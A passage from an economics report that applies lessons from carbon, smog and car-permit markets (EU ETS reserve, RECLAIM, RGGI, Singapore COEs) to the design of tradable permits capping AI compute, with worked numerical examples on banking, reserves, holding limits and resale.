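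Their remedy, modified banking, applies an interest rate to the permits themselves. At 10%, a firm that borrowed one permit would owe 1.1 a year later, and use would return to 100 in both years. But when demand is growing fast, the same rule would make the surge worse, because each saved permit would grow to 1.1. The government would have to make saved permits shrink instead. In the main example, firms would have no reason to bank permits if each saved permit counted as only half a permit next year. It would then be worth half of $220, or $110, which after a year's interest at 10% is equivalent to the $100 they could get now.

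To choose the right rate, the regulator would need to know how harm changes over time and what it costs firms to cut back. Leiby and Rubin conceded this when they extended the scheme in 2001, as Hasegawa and Salant recount. A regulator who knew that much might prefer to issue the right number of permits each year and forbid banking.

### Announced changes

Firms can bank permits, saving them for later use, so an announcement about next year's supply affects how many they use this year. Suppose demand is P = 200 − q in both years, and the government announces that it will release 100 permits this year but only 60 next year. Without banking, the price would rise from $100 to $140. With banking, firms save 14.3 permits, and the price rises from $114.3 to $125.7. Firms therefore use 14% fewer permits this year than they would without banking, even though the government has not yet cut the supply.

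Schennach studied this pattern for the US acid rain programme, whose supply of permits fell on a date that everyone knew in advance. In her model, the price doesn't jump on that date, because anyone who saw a jump coming would buy beforehand. Firms keep using saved permits for some time afterwards, and the smaller supply determines the price only when those run out. Under a limit on AI, the slowdown would begin before the tighter schedule did, but it would reach its full effect only some time after. If officials tightened the schedule because models had become dangerous, developers might still have a large stock of permits to use.

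Announcing a larger future release encourages firms to delay projects. If the release is due to rise from 100 permits this year to 140 next year, the price would fall from $100 to $60. A developer whose project needs 10 permits would save $400 by waiting, and would wait unless the delay cost it more than that. Anyone with banked permits would sell or use them before the price fell. If the law allowed borrowing, firms would instead use some of next year's extra permits this year, raising this year's use to about 124.

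Doubts about whether the limit will last also discourage saving. In the main example, suppose firms expect a 50% chance that lawmakers will repeal the limit before the second year. A saved permit would then be worth either $220 or nothing, for an average of $110, which is worth $100 today after accounting for interest. Firms would be no better off saving the permit than using it now. They would have a reason to use their permits while permits still had value, and to delay other projects until they no longer needed permits.

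Hoarding is harder to prevent if permits cover the purchase of chips, because a firm that may not save permits can use them all to buy chips and store those instead. The incentive to hoard is strongest before the scheme starts, when nobody needs a permit, so a long gap between announcement and enforcement encourages a rush to buy. The government could reduce the rush by counting chips that firms already own against their later allowances. Stored chips lose value as better ones appear, but a developer worried about a shortage may accept the loss.

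Expected scarcity also makes substitutes for permits more valuable. If a firm uses 100 permits a year, a method that halves the compute it needs saves $5,000 when permits are $100 each and $11,000 when they are $220. A pollution regulator wants firms to respond this way, because a firm that installs a filter emits less. But AI developers can use the saving to build more capable models with the same number of permits, so the limit encourages research that makes it less effective.

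The regulator could respond by releasing fewer permits as methods improve, but developers would anticipate that. In a similar problem that Biglaiser and colleagues modelled in 1995, summarised by Hasegawa and Salant, the best number of pollution permits depends on what equipment firms have installed, so a government that cannot commit to a plan will want to change it once firms have invested. A tax does not have this problem in that model. Under an AI limit, a developer that expected officials to cut its permits after every breakthrough would gain less from efficient methods and have a reason to hide the ones it found.

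### Expiry dates and holding limits

A government that wants to allow some saving can put an expiry date on permits. If all 100 permits are valid for one calendar year, firms can save them within the year but not carry them into the next. Use can still bunch around the reset date, as it can under any calendar limit.

A single expiry date also makes prices unstable. Cason describes laboratory sessions that Carlson and colleagues ran for the air-quality regulator in Los Angeles. Prices spiked when traders unexpectedly needed more permits, and fell to near zero when they needed fewer and sold the surplus. The researchers then made some permits expire in December and others in June, each still lasting 12 months. Prices became much steadier because traders could cover pollution at any moment with either type. Although the evidence came from just two sessions, it convinced the regulator to adopt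 overlapping dates. Holland and Moore found in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?* that plants there used a considerable proportion of permits from the opposite cycle.

Overlapping dates would also help to control pace. Suppose the government issues 50 permits every January and 50 every July, each valid for a year. Around an expiry date, a holder who had saved everything could use 150 units within a few days: 50 from the batch about to expire, 50 from the other current batch and 50 from the new one. With a single date, the figure is 200. With k equal batches a year, it is

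100 × (1 + 1/k),

so monthly batches would bring it down to about 108. A token bucket caps such bursts directly, whereas expiry dates cap them only through the age of the permits. Expiry also encourages waste, because a firm with a permit that is about to lapse may as well use it on work of little value.

Holding limits restrict how many permits one firm can own. *Holding Limits in California's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Cap-and-Trade Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2013) explains that these limits are meant to stop a firm from buying up permits, keeping some off the market and selling the rest at a higher price. To profit, the firm must control enough permits to raise the price by withholding some and still have enough left to sell.

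Suppose buyers badly need permits, and withholding five would raise the price from $100 to $150. A firm that had bought 40 permits for $4,000 could sell 35 for $5,250 and make $1,250. A firm with 10 permits would sell five for $750 and lose $250. A firm would break even with 15 permits, so a holding limit below 15 would make withholding unprofitable.

It is hard to set a single limit on how many permits a firm may hold, because firms differ greatly in size. In California, the largest polluters needed nearly 100 times as many permits as the median firm, so a limit that was loose for most firms could be far too tight for the largest. The state let firms keep extra permits, roughly in proportion to their expected emissions, in a separate account from which they could not resell them. Borenstein and colleagues noted that this could leave permits stuck with firms that didn't need them, for example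 if refineries needed more than they had planned and power companies needed fewer. They recommended limiting what a firm holds beyond its own needs.

That would be harder in AI, because a developer could justify almost any stockpile by announcing plans for a large training run. A developer might also buy permits just to keep them from a rival. It could benefit without reselling any, so the break-even calculation would not protect the market.

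Holding limits also restrict banking, because a firm cannot save more permits than it is allowed to hold. *Elements of emission market design* tested tight limits in laboratory markets modelled on California's and found that they substantially reduced banking, made permits harder to trade and caused larger price swings. It also warned that the limits might make manipulation more likely. A regulator trying to prevent surges wants less banking, but has to accept larger price swings in return.

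### Fixing the price or the quantity

The government could instead charge a fee for each unit of compute. If officials knew demand exactly, the choice would not matter. With demand of P = 200 − q, a fee of $100 and a supply of 100 permits both lead to 100 units of use. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, asks which method does better when officials must commit themselves before they know the true costs. His answer is a formula for the expected advantage of fixing the price:

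Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here the government is trying to obtain restraint. C″ measures how quickly the cost of one more unit of restraint rises, B″ measures how quickly its benefit changes, and σ² is the variance of the officials' error about marginal cost. Because further restraint brings smaller and smaller benefits, B″ is negative. Writing c for C″ and b for −B″ gives a simpler form:

Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

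For a limit on compute, c is the slope of firms' demand for permits, and b is how much more harm each unit does than the one before. If b is larger than c, Δ is negative and the government should fix the quantity. Larger errors make the choice of method matter more, but they never change which method is better.

For example, suppose officials expect demand of P = 200 − q, but it is equally likely to turn out to be 240 − q or 160 − q. The hundredth unit does $100 of harm, and each further unit does $2 more than the last. With 100 permits, firms use 100 units in either case. With a fee of $100, they use 140 units when demand is high. The extra 40 are worth $4,800 to them but do $5,600 of harm. When demand is low, they use 60 units, which loses $3,200 of value and avoids $2,400 of harm. The fee is $800 worse than the permits in both cases, which matches the formula with σ² = 1,600, c = 1 and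 b = 2. If each unit did only 50 cents more harm than the last, the fee would be $400 better.

Quantity controls are most valuable when harm rises abruptly past a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. If AI becomes dangerous mainly when it advances faster than people can repair software and test models, a fee based on a wrong estimate of demand could let development pass that threshold.

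Quantity controls may suit AI for another reason. When models turn out to be more useful than expected, firms will pay more for compute, and the same abilities may also make compute more dangerous. Suppose that in the example, whenever the price firms will pay rises or falls by $40, the harm from each unit rises or falls by $40 too. The 100th unit is then worth exactly as much as the harm it does, whether demand is high or low. A fixed supply of 100 is ideal in both cases, while a fee lets use rise when compute is most dangerous. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) found something similar in a model of two economies with a shared pollutant. Lasting shocks to costs, which also shift the harm curve, mattered as much to the choice between a fee and a fixed quantity as the slopes did.

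In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) added permits that firms can move freely between two periods. He assumed that firms know both periods' costs from the start, which should make this freedom as useful as possible. Even so, banking and borrowing was never the best policy. The table applies his formulas to the same example over two years, with independent errors and no interest. It shows average gains or losses compared with a fixed 100 permits a year.

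| Extra harm from each further unit | Free banking and borrowing | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | +$400 | +$800 |
| $2 | −$800 | −$1,600 |

Letting firms bank permits for later or borrow from future years makes permits work partly like a fee, because use can vary from year to year even though the total is fixed. When harm rises steeply with the rate of use, this flexibility makes outcomes worse, and the best policy is a fixed amount each year with no banking or borrowing. This result assumes that harm depends on each year's use. If only the two-year total mattered, Weitzman notes, banking and borrowing would always beat fixed annual amounts. His model also leaves out durable investment and long-term innovation, both of which are central to AI.

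### When officials can revise the limit

In these models, officials make one decision and keep it for the whole period. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2020) lets officials revise it. If firms can move permits over time, today's price depends on what firms expect officials to do next, and so does the choice between prices and quantities.

Suppose demand is high for two years, at P = 240 − q. The hundredth unit used each year again does $100 of harm, and each further unit does $2 more harm than the one before. The ideal is then 113.3 units a year at a price of $126.7. Officials have already released 100 permits for the first year, but firms expect them to adjust the second year's supply so that the price reaches $126.7. If we ignore interest, firms would borrow 13.3 permits from the second year, and first-year use would reach the ideal before officials adjusted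 supply. With a fee of $100 instead of permits, firms would use 140 units a year until officials raised the fee.

Expectations can also be wrong. If firms thought that officials would give in to pressure and let the price fall to $60, they would borrow until use reached 180 units in the first year. The more steeply harm rises with use, the more damage this mistake would do. A ban on borrowing would hold use to 100 units plus whatever firms had already banked, but it would also prevent the helpful adjustment. Weitzman objected that Pizer and Prest's approach requires a great deal of human rationality, because firms and officials must each correctly predict what the other will do. Such predictions would be especially hard in a new market with few firms and little history.

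Officials could avoid much of this guesswork by announcing in advance how supply will respond to price. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) found in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* that such a rule does better in competitive markets than either a fixed price or a fixed quantity. In the example, the government would offer the hundredth permit at $100 and charge $2 more for each one after that. Firms would buy 113.3 permits when demand was high and 86.7 when it was low, which is the ideal number in each case. If harm rises steeply with speed, the price of extra permits must also rise steeply, and the rule comes close to a fixed cap. But the rule relies on officials knowing how harmful each unit is. If a leap in capability raised both demand and danger, the rule would release more permits when the government ought to hold supply steady.

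## What have permit auctions shown about keeping a capped market stable?

Most large permit markets began with too many permits. Officials set the supply years ahead using forecasts of demand, and companies then needed fewer permits than forecast because of a recession, a cheaper fuel or a mistake in the data. Shortages have been rarer but more disruptive.

### Surplus and collapse in the EU carbon market

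The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Companies in the market need one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments set the first limits without reliable records of past emissions and issued too many permits. *The EU ETS phase IV reform*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, reports that the price had averaged around €20 a tonne but fell sharply when actual emissions figures came out in April 2006. Companies could not carry these permits past 2007, so by the end of that year they were almost worthless.

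From 2008, companies in the EU carbon market could save unused permits for later years. The financial crisis then cut industrial output while governments kept issuing permits on schedule. By the end of 2012, companies had saved 1.75 billion permits, about a year's worth of emissions. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) notes that this figure reflects about 1.1 billion international credits. Companies earned or bought these credits from projects that cut emissions outside the EU, and could use them in place of permits. Without the credits, the surplus would have been much smaller. A cap on compute would be weakened in a similar way if companies could meet it with credits from countries that counted chips less carefully.

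The EU first responded by delaying sales. Between 2014 and 2016, it held back 900 million permits it had planned to auction, according to Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading*. It meant to sell them later, so the total supply did not change. Companies already had a large stock of permits, so the delay never left them short and did little to raise the price, as the theory of banking predicts. The price averaged only €5.80 from 2013 to mid-2017.

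### The Market Stability Reserve

In 2015 EU lawmakers agreed on an automatic rule, the Market Stability Reserve, which has adjusted auctions since 2019. Each year the Commission publishes the number of unused permits in circulation, N. Under the current rules, N determines how many permits the EU adds to or withholds from auctions over 12 months.

| Unused permits, N | Change in the number auctioned |
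|---|---|
| Below 400 million | 100 million more |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| 833 to 1,096 million | N − 833 million fewer |
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of N fewer |

The threshold of 833 million comes from the original rules, under which the reserve took 12% of the surplus and at least 100 million permits. As the European Commission explains, 12% of 833 million is 100 million. In 2018 lawmakers doubled the rate to 24%, so crossing the threshold by a single permit would have removed about 200 million from auctions. The band from 833 to 1,096 million now prevents that jump, because both formulas give 263 million at its upper end. There is still a jump at the bottom, where a surplus of 401 million releases nothing but one of 399 million releases 100 million. *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) reports that officials chose 100 million because it was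 about 5% of annual emissions at the time, so the same release becomes a larger shock as the market shrinks.

Companies held 1,023 million unused permits at the end of 2025, so the EU will withhold 190 million from auction between September 2026 and August 2027. The last of these cuts will come 20 months after the count. That delay may be acceptable for power stations and steelworks, but frontier compute has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in 20 months.

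At first, the reserve only postponed permit sales, as the earlier delay had done. Under the 2018 reform, the EU began in 2023 to permanently cancel permits in the reserve above a certain number, now 400 million. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times in *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* (2026). That is almost two years of emissions at the 2018 rate. The permit price averaged €16 in 2018, and S&P Global reported €79.11 on 17 July 2026. A faster decline in the cap also contributed to the increase.

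A higher permit price can still be volatile. In *The EU emissions trading system at a crossroads*, Pahle and Quemin doubt how much stability the reserve provides and argue that its complicated rules encourage speculation. Companies now have to predict both the demand for permits and how the reserve will react to it.

They also have to predict what lawmakers will do. In April 2026, after EU leaders raised concerns about high energy prices, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. Parliament and the member states agreed in October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold to 700 million. Adnkronos reported in *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* that Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, and that only formal adoption by the member states remained.

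A wider review began in July. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) sets out a plan to cut the reserve's intake rate back to 12% after 2030 and to lower the cap more slowly, by 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.4% in 2028–30. The Commission argues that the present rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which goes further than EU climate law requires. Lawmakers designed the reserve to adjust supply automatically, but they have revised its rules repeatedly, tightening them when permits were cheap and loosening them when permits became expensive.

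### How an announced cut in demand can raise emissions

Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant does not change total emissions, because the plant's owner sells its unused permits and another company emits instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, pointed out that closing the plant now would lower total emissions, because more permits would go unused, the reserve would take in more of them, and the EU would eventually cancel the excess. Perino calculated that cutting demand by one tonne in 2018 would lower total emissions by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes.

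The effect reverses when companies expect the cut in advance. *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) explains that companies have less reason to save permits for later, when they will need fewer. They bank fewer permits today, so the reserve takes in fewer and the EU cancels fewer. Companies can then emit more in total than if no one had announced the policy.

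The earlier two-year market shows how this works. The government releases 100 permits a year, and demand is P = 200 − q in the first year and P = 320 − q in the second. With no interest, banking makes the two prices equal. A reserve cancels one permit from the second year's supply for every four that firms bank.

| | Banked | Cancelled | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand | 68.6 | 17.1 | 182.9 |
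| Demand 20 lower in year 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 180.0 |
| Demand 20 lower in year 2, known in advance | 57.1 | 14.3 | 185.7 |

An immediate fall in demand reduces the total by 2.9 units, and an expected fall of the same size raises it by 2.9.

Gerlagh and his co-authors found much larger effects when they simulated the EU market up to 2066. If demand fell by one tonne in 2020 without warning, total emissions fell by 0.97 tonnes. If the EU announced in 2020 that demand would fall by one tonne in 2048 or later, total emissions rose by 0.86 tonnes. The simulated effects are large because a change in banking affects the reserve's intake every year for decades.

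The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. These figures come from a simulation in which companies foresee the market perfectly, which the economists admit is a strong assumption. Few companies decide how many permits to save based on demand 28 years away. In the simulation, the intake rate also falls to 12% in 2024, but the EU later kept it at 24% until 2030.

Later researchers have accepted the mechanism and studied which policies trigger it. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2025), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, find that some national measures reduce total emissions under a carbon market while others raise them, depending on their design, location and timing. Gerlagh and his co-authors do not want to abolish the reserve, because it has reduced emissions overall. They suggest that when a government announces a future cut in demand, it should also cancel some future permits,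 or that the EU should base cancellations on the permit price. An expected fall in demand lowers the price immediately, so a price rule would cancel more permits rather than fewer. Perino also argued for linking supply to price in an interview, *Emissions trading* (Universität Hamburg, 2018).

A compute regulator who copied the EU's reserve would have the same problem whenever developers expected to need fewer permits later. If developers knew that a method due next year would halve the compute they needed, they would use their saved permits now. The regulator would see a small stock, conclude that permits were scarce and leave more of them on the market.

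Sudden changes in supply can also allow more than one price for the same demand. In the simulation, starting prices of €21.00, €21.30 and €21.40 were all consistent with the same demand, because a slightly higher price led to a little more banking and pushed the market across one of the reserve's thresholds. Total cancellations differed by almost 200 million permits between the lowest and highest prices, about as much as the Netherlands emits in a year. Near a threshold, a large company could buy enough permits to trigger a withdrawal and then sell them at a higher price. This would be easier in a market with only a few large buyers, such as frontier AI.

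### The Los Angeles price spike

The Los Angeles market had the opposite problem. In 1994 the region's air-quality regulator started RECLAIM, a permit market for about 390 factories, refineries and power stations that emitted nitrogen and sulphur oxides. It gave away permits based on a peak year between 1989 and 1992, so at first most companies had more than they needed. Permits were cheap, and many companies put off installing pollution filters. The supply of permits fell each year on schedule and matched actual emissions around the end of the decade.

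When California ran short of power during its electricity crisis in the summer of 2000, old gas-fired plants around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. They needed more permits immediately, but companies could not save surplus permits from earlier years, and overlapping expiry dates gave them only a few months of flexibility. The average price of a permit for one ton of nitrogen oxides rose from about $4,300 in 1999 to more than $40,000 in 2000.

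High permit prices could not reduce emissions much in the short run, because filters take many months to order and install and the state needed the electricity. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market, ordered them to install filters and charged them $15,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their permits. The plants did not return to normal trading until 2007.

Banking would have softened the shock, but only by letting companies use the excess permits of the 1990s, which is the kind of surge that a limit on pace is meant to prevent. A regulator that bans banking should decide beforehand how else it will handle an emergency. The Los Angeles regulator had to improvise, and it gave a market exemption to the companies that had put off buying filters.

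### Reserve prices and extra supply in the United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in northeastern US states, has sold most of its permits at quarterly auctions since 2008. All winning bidders pay the same price, no bidder may buy more than a quarter of the permits on offer, and the states do not sell below a reserve price, initially $1.86 a ton.

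RGGI also began with far too many permits. The cap was 188 million tons a year, but cheap natural gas displaced coal, and emissions had fallen to about half the cap by 2012. For much of 2010–2012, the auction price stayed at the reserve price and many permits went unsold. States retired many of these and cut the cap by 45% in 2014. The reserve price kept part of the surplus out of companies' hands while the states negotiated.

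In 2014 the states also created a reserve of extra permits that they would sell only if the price reached a set level. That year they offered 5 million at $4 and sold all of them at the first auction. In 2015 the trigger price rose to $6, and buyers took the whole reserve of 10 million, but the auction price still reached $6.02. In March 2024 buyers took the entire year's reserve of 8.4 million at $16. A reserve like this can slow a price rise only until its permits run out.

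A limited reserve suits a limit on pace because it keeps a cap on the total released. If a regulator releases 100 permits a year and has a reserve of 10, buyers can get at most 110, however much they are willing to pay. Selling unlimited permits at a ceiling price would keep prices more stable but remove the cap on quantity whenever demand was high. California began with a limited reserve and in 2021 added a ceiling price at which companies can buy as many permits as they need for compliance. The state must spend the proceeds on cutting emissions elsewhere. That may work for carbon dioxide, but a regulator who sold unlimited permits for dangerous training runs could not cancel the danger by paying someone else to run fewer chips.

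The source of the extra permits also matters, because it determines whether selling them can raise total emissions. RGGI added its reserve on top of the cap. California filled its first reserve with permits from under the cap, so selling them could change when companies emitted but could not raise total emissions above what the state had planned.

California's floor price was severely tested in 2016, when companies were challenging the auctions in court and it was unclear whether the market could legally continue after 2020. At the May auction, companies bought only about a tenth of the current permits on offer. The price stayed at the floor, and the state held back the unsold permits until demand recovered. Without the floor, permits that might soon have no value would have sold for very little, and companies could have stocked up on them cheaply. In 2017 legislators extended the programme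 to 2030, and sales returned to normal.

In a 2016 study, Charles Holt and William Shobe compared the two approaches in laboratory markets. Participants acted as firms that bought permits at auction, traded and banked them, and earned money based on their performance. Supply declined over time, and random shocks changed how many permits the firms could use profitably. Some groups had no stabilising rule. Others had either a quantity rule like the EU's, which changed auction supply according to how many permits participants had banked, or a price collar, which combined a price floor with a ceiling. The price collar reduced price swings and left less of the possible profit unrealised. The quantity rule did worse on both measures. The markets were small and lasted only a few hours, but they were a fair test of the EU's rule, since participants knew exactly how it worked and legislators could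 not change it.

A price rule also interacts more simply with other policies. *Overlapping climate policies* (Ritz, 2024) gives a formula for the waterbed effect, the share of a policy's emissions cut that is offset by increases elsewhere under the cap. In markets such as California's, this share equals one minus the probability that the price reaches the floor or ceiling. If that probability is 30%, a policy that cuts demand by 100 tonnes lowers total emissions by about 30 tonnes on average, because unused permits stay with the state when the price is at the floor.

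The EU is strengthening its measures to stabilise carbon markets, while Britain is giving one up. For its planned second carbon market, which will cover fuel for buildings and road transport, the EU has doubled the number of permits it can release when the price passes €45 (in 2020 prices), from 20 million to 40 million. It has also replaced a sudden release of permits at a fixed surplus with a gradual one, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Britain sets a minimum price at its auctions but will drop it when it links its market to the EU's, which both sides plan for 2028. National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems* describes a new British reserve, starting with 29.5 million permits, that will partly replace the minimum price. Countries that link their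 permit markets have to agree on how to stabilise them, and the smaller partner may have to accept the larger one's rules.

### Singapore's car permits

Singapore has auctioned the right to own a car since 1990. Each permit, called a Certificate of Entitlement, lasts ten years. Auctions now take place twice a month, and all winners in a category pay the same price. This system resembles a limit on chips more closely than a carbon market does, because each permit covers a durable machine rather than one use of it.

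The number of new permits depends mainly on how many vehicles their owners have taken off the road:

new permits = vehicles deregistered + allowed growth + adjustments.

The government at first allowed growth of 3% a year. It reduced the rate in stages and set it to zero for cars in 2018, so the number of cars stays roughly constant while buyers compete for replacement permits.

The formula controls the total well but makes the supply of new permits uneven. Suppose the government normally issues 100 permits a year but issues 200 in one year. Those 200 permits expire ten years later, so the formula releases 200 again, and the bulge returns every decade. Owners can make this cycle less regular by scrapping cars early or paying to renew a permit for five or ten years, but Singapore issued so many permits in the mid-2000s that the cycle remained obvious. A permit for a smaller car cost more than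 S$90,000 at the start of 2013, when few permits were available. The price fell to around S$25,000 in late 2018, after many old permits had expired, and reached S$106,000 in October 2023.

Twice-monthly auctions could not prevent this cycle, because they only split each quarter's supply into smaller batches. In 2023 the transport authority began basing supply on average deregistrations over the previous four quarters. It also brought forward some permits from years when it expected a glut. In the example, spreading the extra 100 permits evenly over five years would give 120 a year instead of 200 in a single year, and the next cycle would be much weaker.

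Replacement permits for chips would produce the same cycle, but faster, because data centres replace chips more often than Singaporeans replace cars. They would also need a different unit, because a new chip can do several times as much computing as the one it replaces, while a new car takes up about as much road as the old one. If each retired chip could be replaced with one new chip, the number of chips would stay constant but total computing power would keep growing.

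Singapore also restricts resale. It let buyers transfer unused permits at first, but restricted this in 1991 after complaints about speculation. A winning bidder for an ordinary car permit now has to register a car with it, although open-category permits remain transferable. After registration, the permit stays with the car and passes to whoever buys it. An owner who scraps the car early gets a refund for the unused years. The permit therefore keeps its value even though the owner can't sell it separately, which gives owners who no longer need a car a financial reason to give up the permit.

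### Auctions and free permits

Governments usually begin by giving permits away, because companies that already pollute have the most to lose and the strongest lobbies. The EU gave away nearly all permits in the first phase of its carbon market and 96% in the second, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Power companies still raised their prices to reflect the permits' market value, and kept the difference as profit. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits.

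Free permits cause a worse problem when the number a company gets depends on its past use. Suppose a developer expects each unit of compute it uses this year to earn it one free permit, worth $100, in each of the next five years. With interest at 10%, those permits are worth $379 today. The developer would profit from running its chips on useless work if the electricity and wear for each unit cost less than that. Inflating a record is easier for a data centre, which can run meaningless calculations, than for a steelmaker, which would have to make and sell more steel. Officials can prevent this by basing permits on a period that ended before anyone expected the scheme, if trustworthy records exist. Los Angeles used earlier years, but it let companies count a peak year, which gave them enough permits to delay real reductions.

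If the government keeps updating the usage figure that determines each firm's free permits, firms still have an incentive to use more after the cap takes effect. Suppose demand is P = 200 − q, the government issues 100 permits a year, and each unit of use earns half a free permit the next year. Firms as a group still cannot use more than 100 units, so the incentive raises the permit price from $100 to about $183. Firms with a claim to free permits can recover part of that price, but a newcomer without one pays it in full.

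The EU now calculates free permits from a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient 10% of plants, so a plant cannot earn more permits by emitting more per tonne of steel (SteelOrbis, *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*). Companies then lobby over the benchmarks. When an update for 2026–30 reduced free permits for some industries, they and several governments objected, and negotiators agreed on about 121 million extra permits (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*). In July the Commission also proposed requiring companies to invest the full value of their free permits in cleaner production within the EU.

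Auctions avoid most of these arguments. They need no record of past use, newcomers can bid on the same terms as established firms, and the public receives the revenue, more than €270 billion in the EU since 2013. Auctions also let a government set a price floor, because it can hold back permits that it has not already given away. The EU's reserve also works by changing the number of permits auctioned, not the number given away. However, auctions favour firms with ready cash, and a company that must buy every permit from the start will oppose the scheme more strongly than one that gets most of them free at first. A government could begin with some free permits based on records of past use and replace them with auctioned ones on fixed dates.

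### Conditions for success

These markets worked when officials could measure what they were capping. The EU could not set a sensible limit until it had verified emissions data, and the permit price collapsed as soon as the data arrived. Carbon dioxide is also a stable unit to cap, since a tonne emitted in 2026 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 2006, whereas the capability developers can get from a FLOP keeps rising.

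These markets also relied on having many buyers. The EU market covers thousands of plants, so no single company can move the price much or do much to block a rival by hoarding permits. In Los Angeles, a few power companies' sudden need for permits disrupted the market for everyone else, even though it had hundreds of participants. A market for frontier training permits would have perhaps a dozen serious bidders, who would know a good deal about one another's plans.

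Resale corrects mistakes in the first allocation, because a plant that closes can sell its permits to one that expands. Officials can also judge from the price whether permits are scarce. Singapore's limits on transferring car permits did less damage than they might have, because a permit can still be transferred with the car.

Finally, the harm from a permit has to be about the same whoever uses it. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a trade between a Polish power station and a Spanish cement works leaves total warming unchanged. Nitrogen oxides do more damage in some places than in others. Los Angeles stopped plants near the coast from using permits issued inland because the wind carries coastal pollution across the whole basin. The harm from AI compute varies even more from one user to another. If a developer that tests its models carefully sells permits to one that does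 not, the danger rises even though total compute stays within the cap.

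## What goes wrong when permits cannot be sold?

A regulator who fears that permits will end up with careless developers can forbid holders to sell them. A ban stops dangerous transfers, but it also stops transfers that would correct a poor first allocation. Which effect is larger depends on how much permit holders differ in the value they get from a permit and in the harm they do with it.

### What resale does

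Suppose a government gives out 80 permits, each good for one unit of compute, and splits them equally between two firms. An extra unit is worth 100 − q dollars to firm A and 60 − q dollars to firm B, where q is the number of units the firm already uses. With 40 permits each, an extra unit is worth $60 to A and $20 to B.

If the firms can trade, A will buy permits from B at a price between those two figures. Each sale makes the next permit less valuable to A and more valuable to B, so they stop when A has 60 permits, B has 20, and one more permit is worth $40 to each. The gain per permit falls steadily from almost $40 on the first sale to almost nothing on the twentieth, so the total gain is half of 20 × $40, or $400.

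Tietenberg (2003) notes a corollary of Montgomery's 1972 analysis: in a competitive market, the final division of permits doesn't depend on who received them first. The table illustrates this for the two firms.

| First allocation (A / B) | Total value without trade | Total value with trade |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| 40 / 40 | $4,800 | $5,200 |
| 80 / 0 | $4,800 | $5,200 |
| 0 / 80 | $1,800 | $5,200 |

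In the last row, B can use only 60 units, so it would leave 20 permits idle while A had none. When trade is legal, the first allocation affects only who gets the money, since 80 permits at $40 each are worth $3,200 to whoever receives them. When trade is illegal, the allocation also affects how much the compute achieves, so officials who forbid resale need to know a good deal about each firm's plans.

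### When harm depends on the holder

Now suppose each unit of compute does h dollars more harm to the public in A's hands than in B's, perhaps because A tests its models less carefully. Moving 20 permits still gains the firms $400, but it adds 20h of harm. The trade is still worthwhile at h = $10, but once h exceeds $20, free trade is worse than no trade.

The government has a third option, which is to charge A a fee of h for every permit it buys from B. After x permits have moved, the next is worth 40 − 2x more to A than to B, so the firms stop when

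40 − 2x = h, or x = 20 − h/2.

The net benefit is then (40 − h)²/4. The fee itself isn't a loss, because the public receives it.

| Extra harm per unit, h | Free trade | No trade | Trade with a fee of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$400 | $0 | +$400 |
| $10 | +$200 | $0 | +$225 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | +$100 |
| $30 | −$200 | $0 | +$25 |
| $40 | −$400 | $0 | $0 |

The fee never does worse than free trade or a ban, because it lets through only the transfers that are worth more than the harm they add. Officials don't need to set it exactly. If the true value of h is $30, any fee between $20 and $40 is better than a ban. But a fee of $10 would let 15 permits move and leave society $75 worse off than a ban.

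A ban requires less of officials, who only have to judge that h is above $20. That makes it attractive when they suspect the harm is very large but cannot quantify it. But a ban preserves any mistake in the first allocation. If h were $60, the best division would give A only 30 permits and B 50, but under a ban A would keep its 40. To correct the split through trade, the government would have to pay the firms $60 for each permit that moved from A to B.

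Economists first met this problem with pollution whose harm depends on where a factory stands. Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* starts from Kenneth Arrow's proposal to treat each combination of a harm, the person who causes it and the person who suffers it as a separate good. Each good would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set its price. Montgomery instead proposed licences to add a certain amount of pollution at a particular place. If one factory's smoke adds twice as much pollution to a town per tonne as another's, that factory needs twice as many licences for that town per tonne.

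The same idea would work for the two firms if a unit of compute did twice as much harm when A used it as when B did. A would have to buy two of B's permits to use one more unit. A would then expand from 40 units to 44, B would shrink from 40 to 32, and total harm would not change. The firms would gain $40 between them, a tenth of what free trade would give them, without making anyone else worse off.

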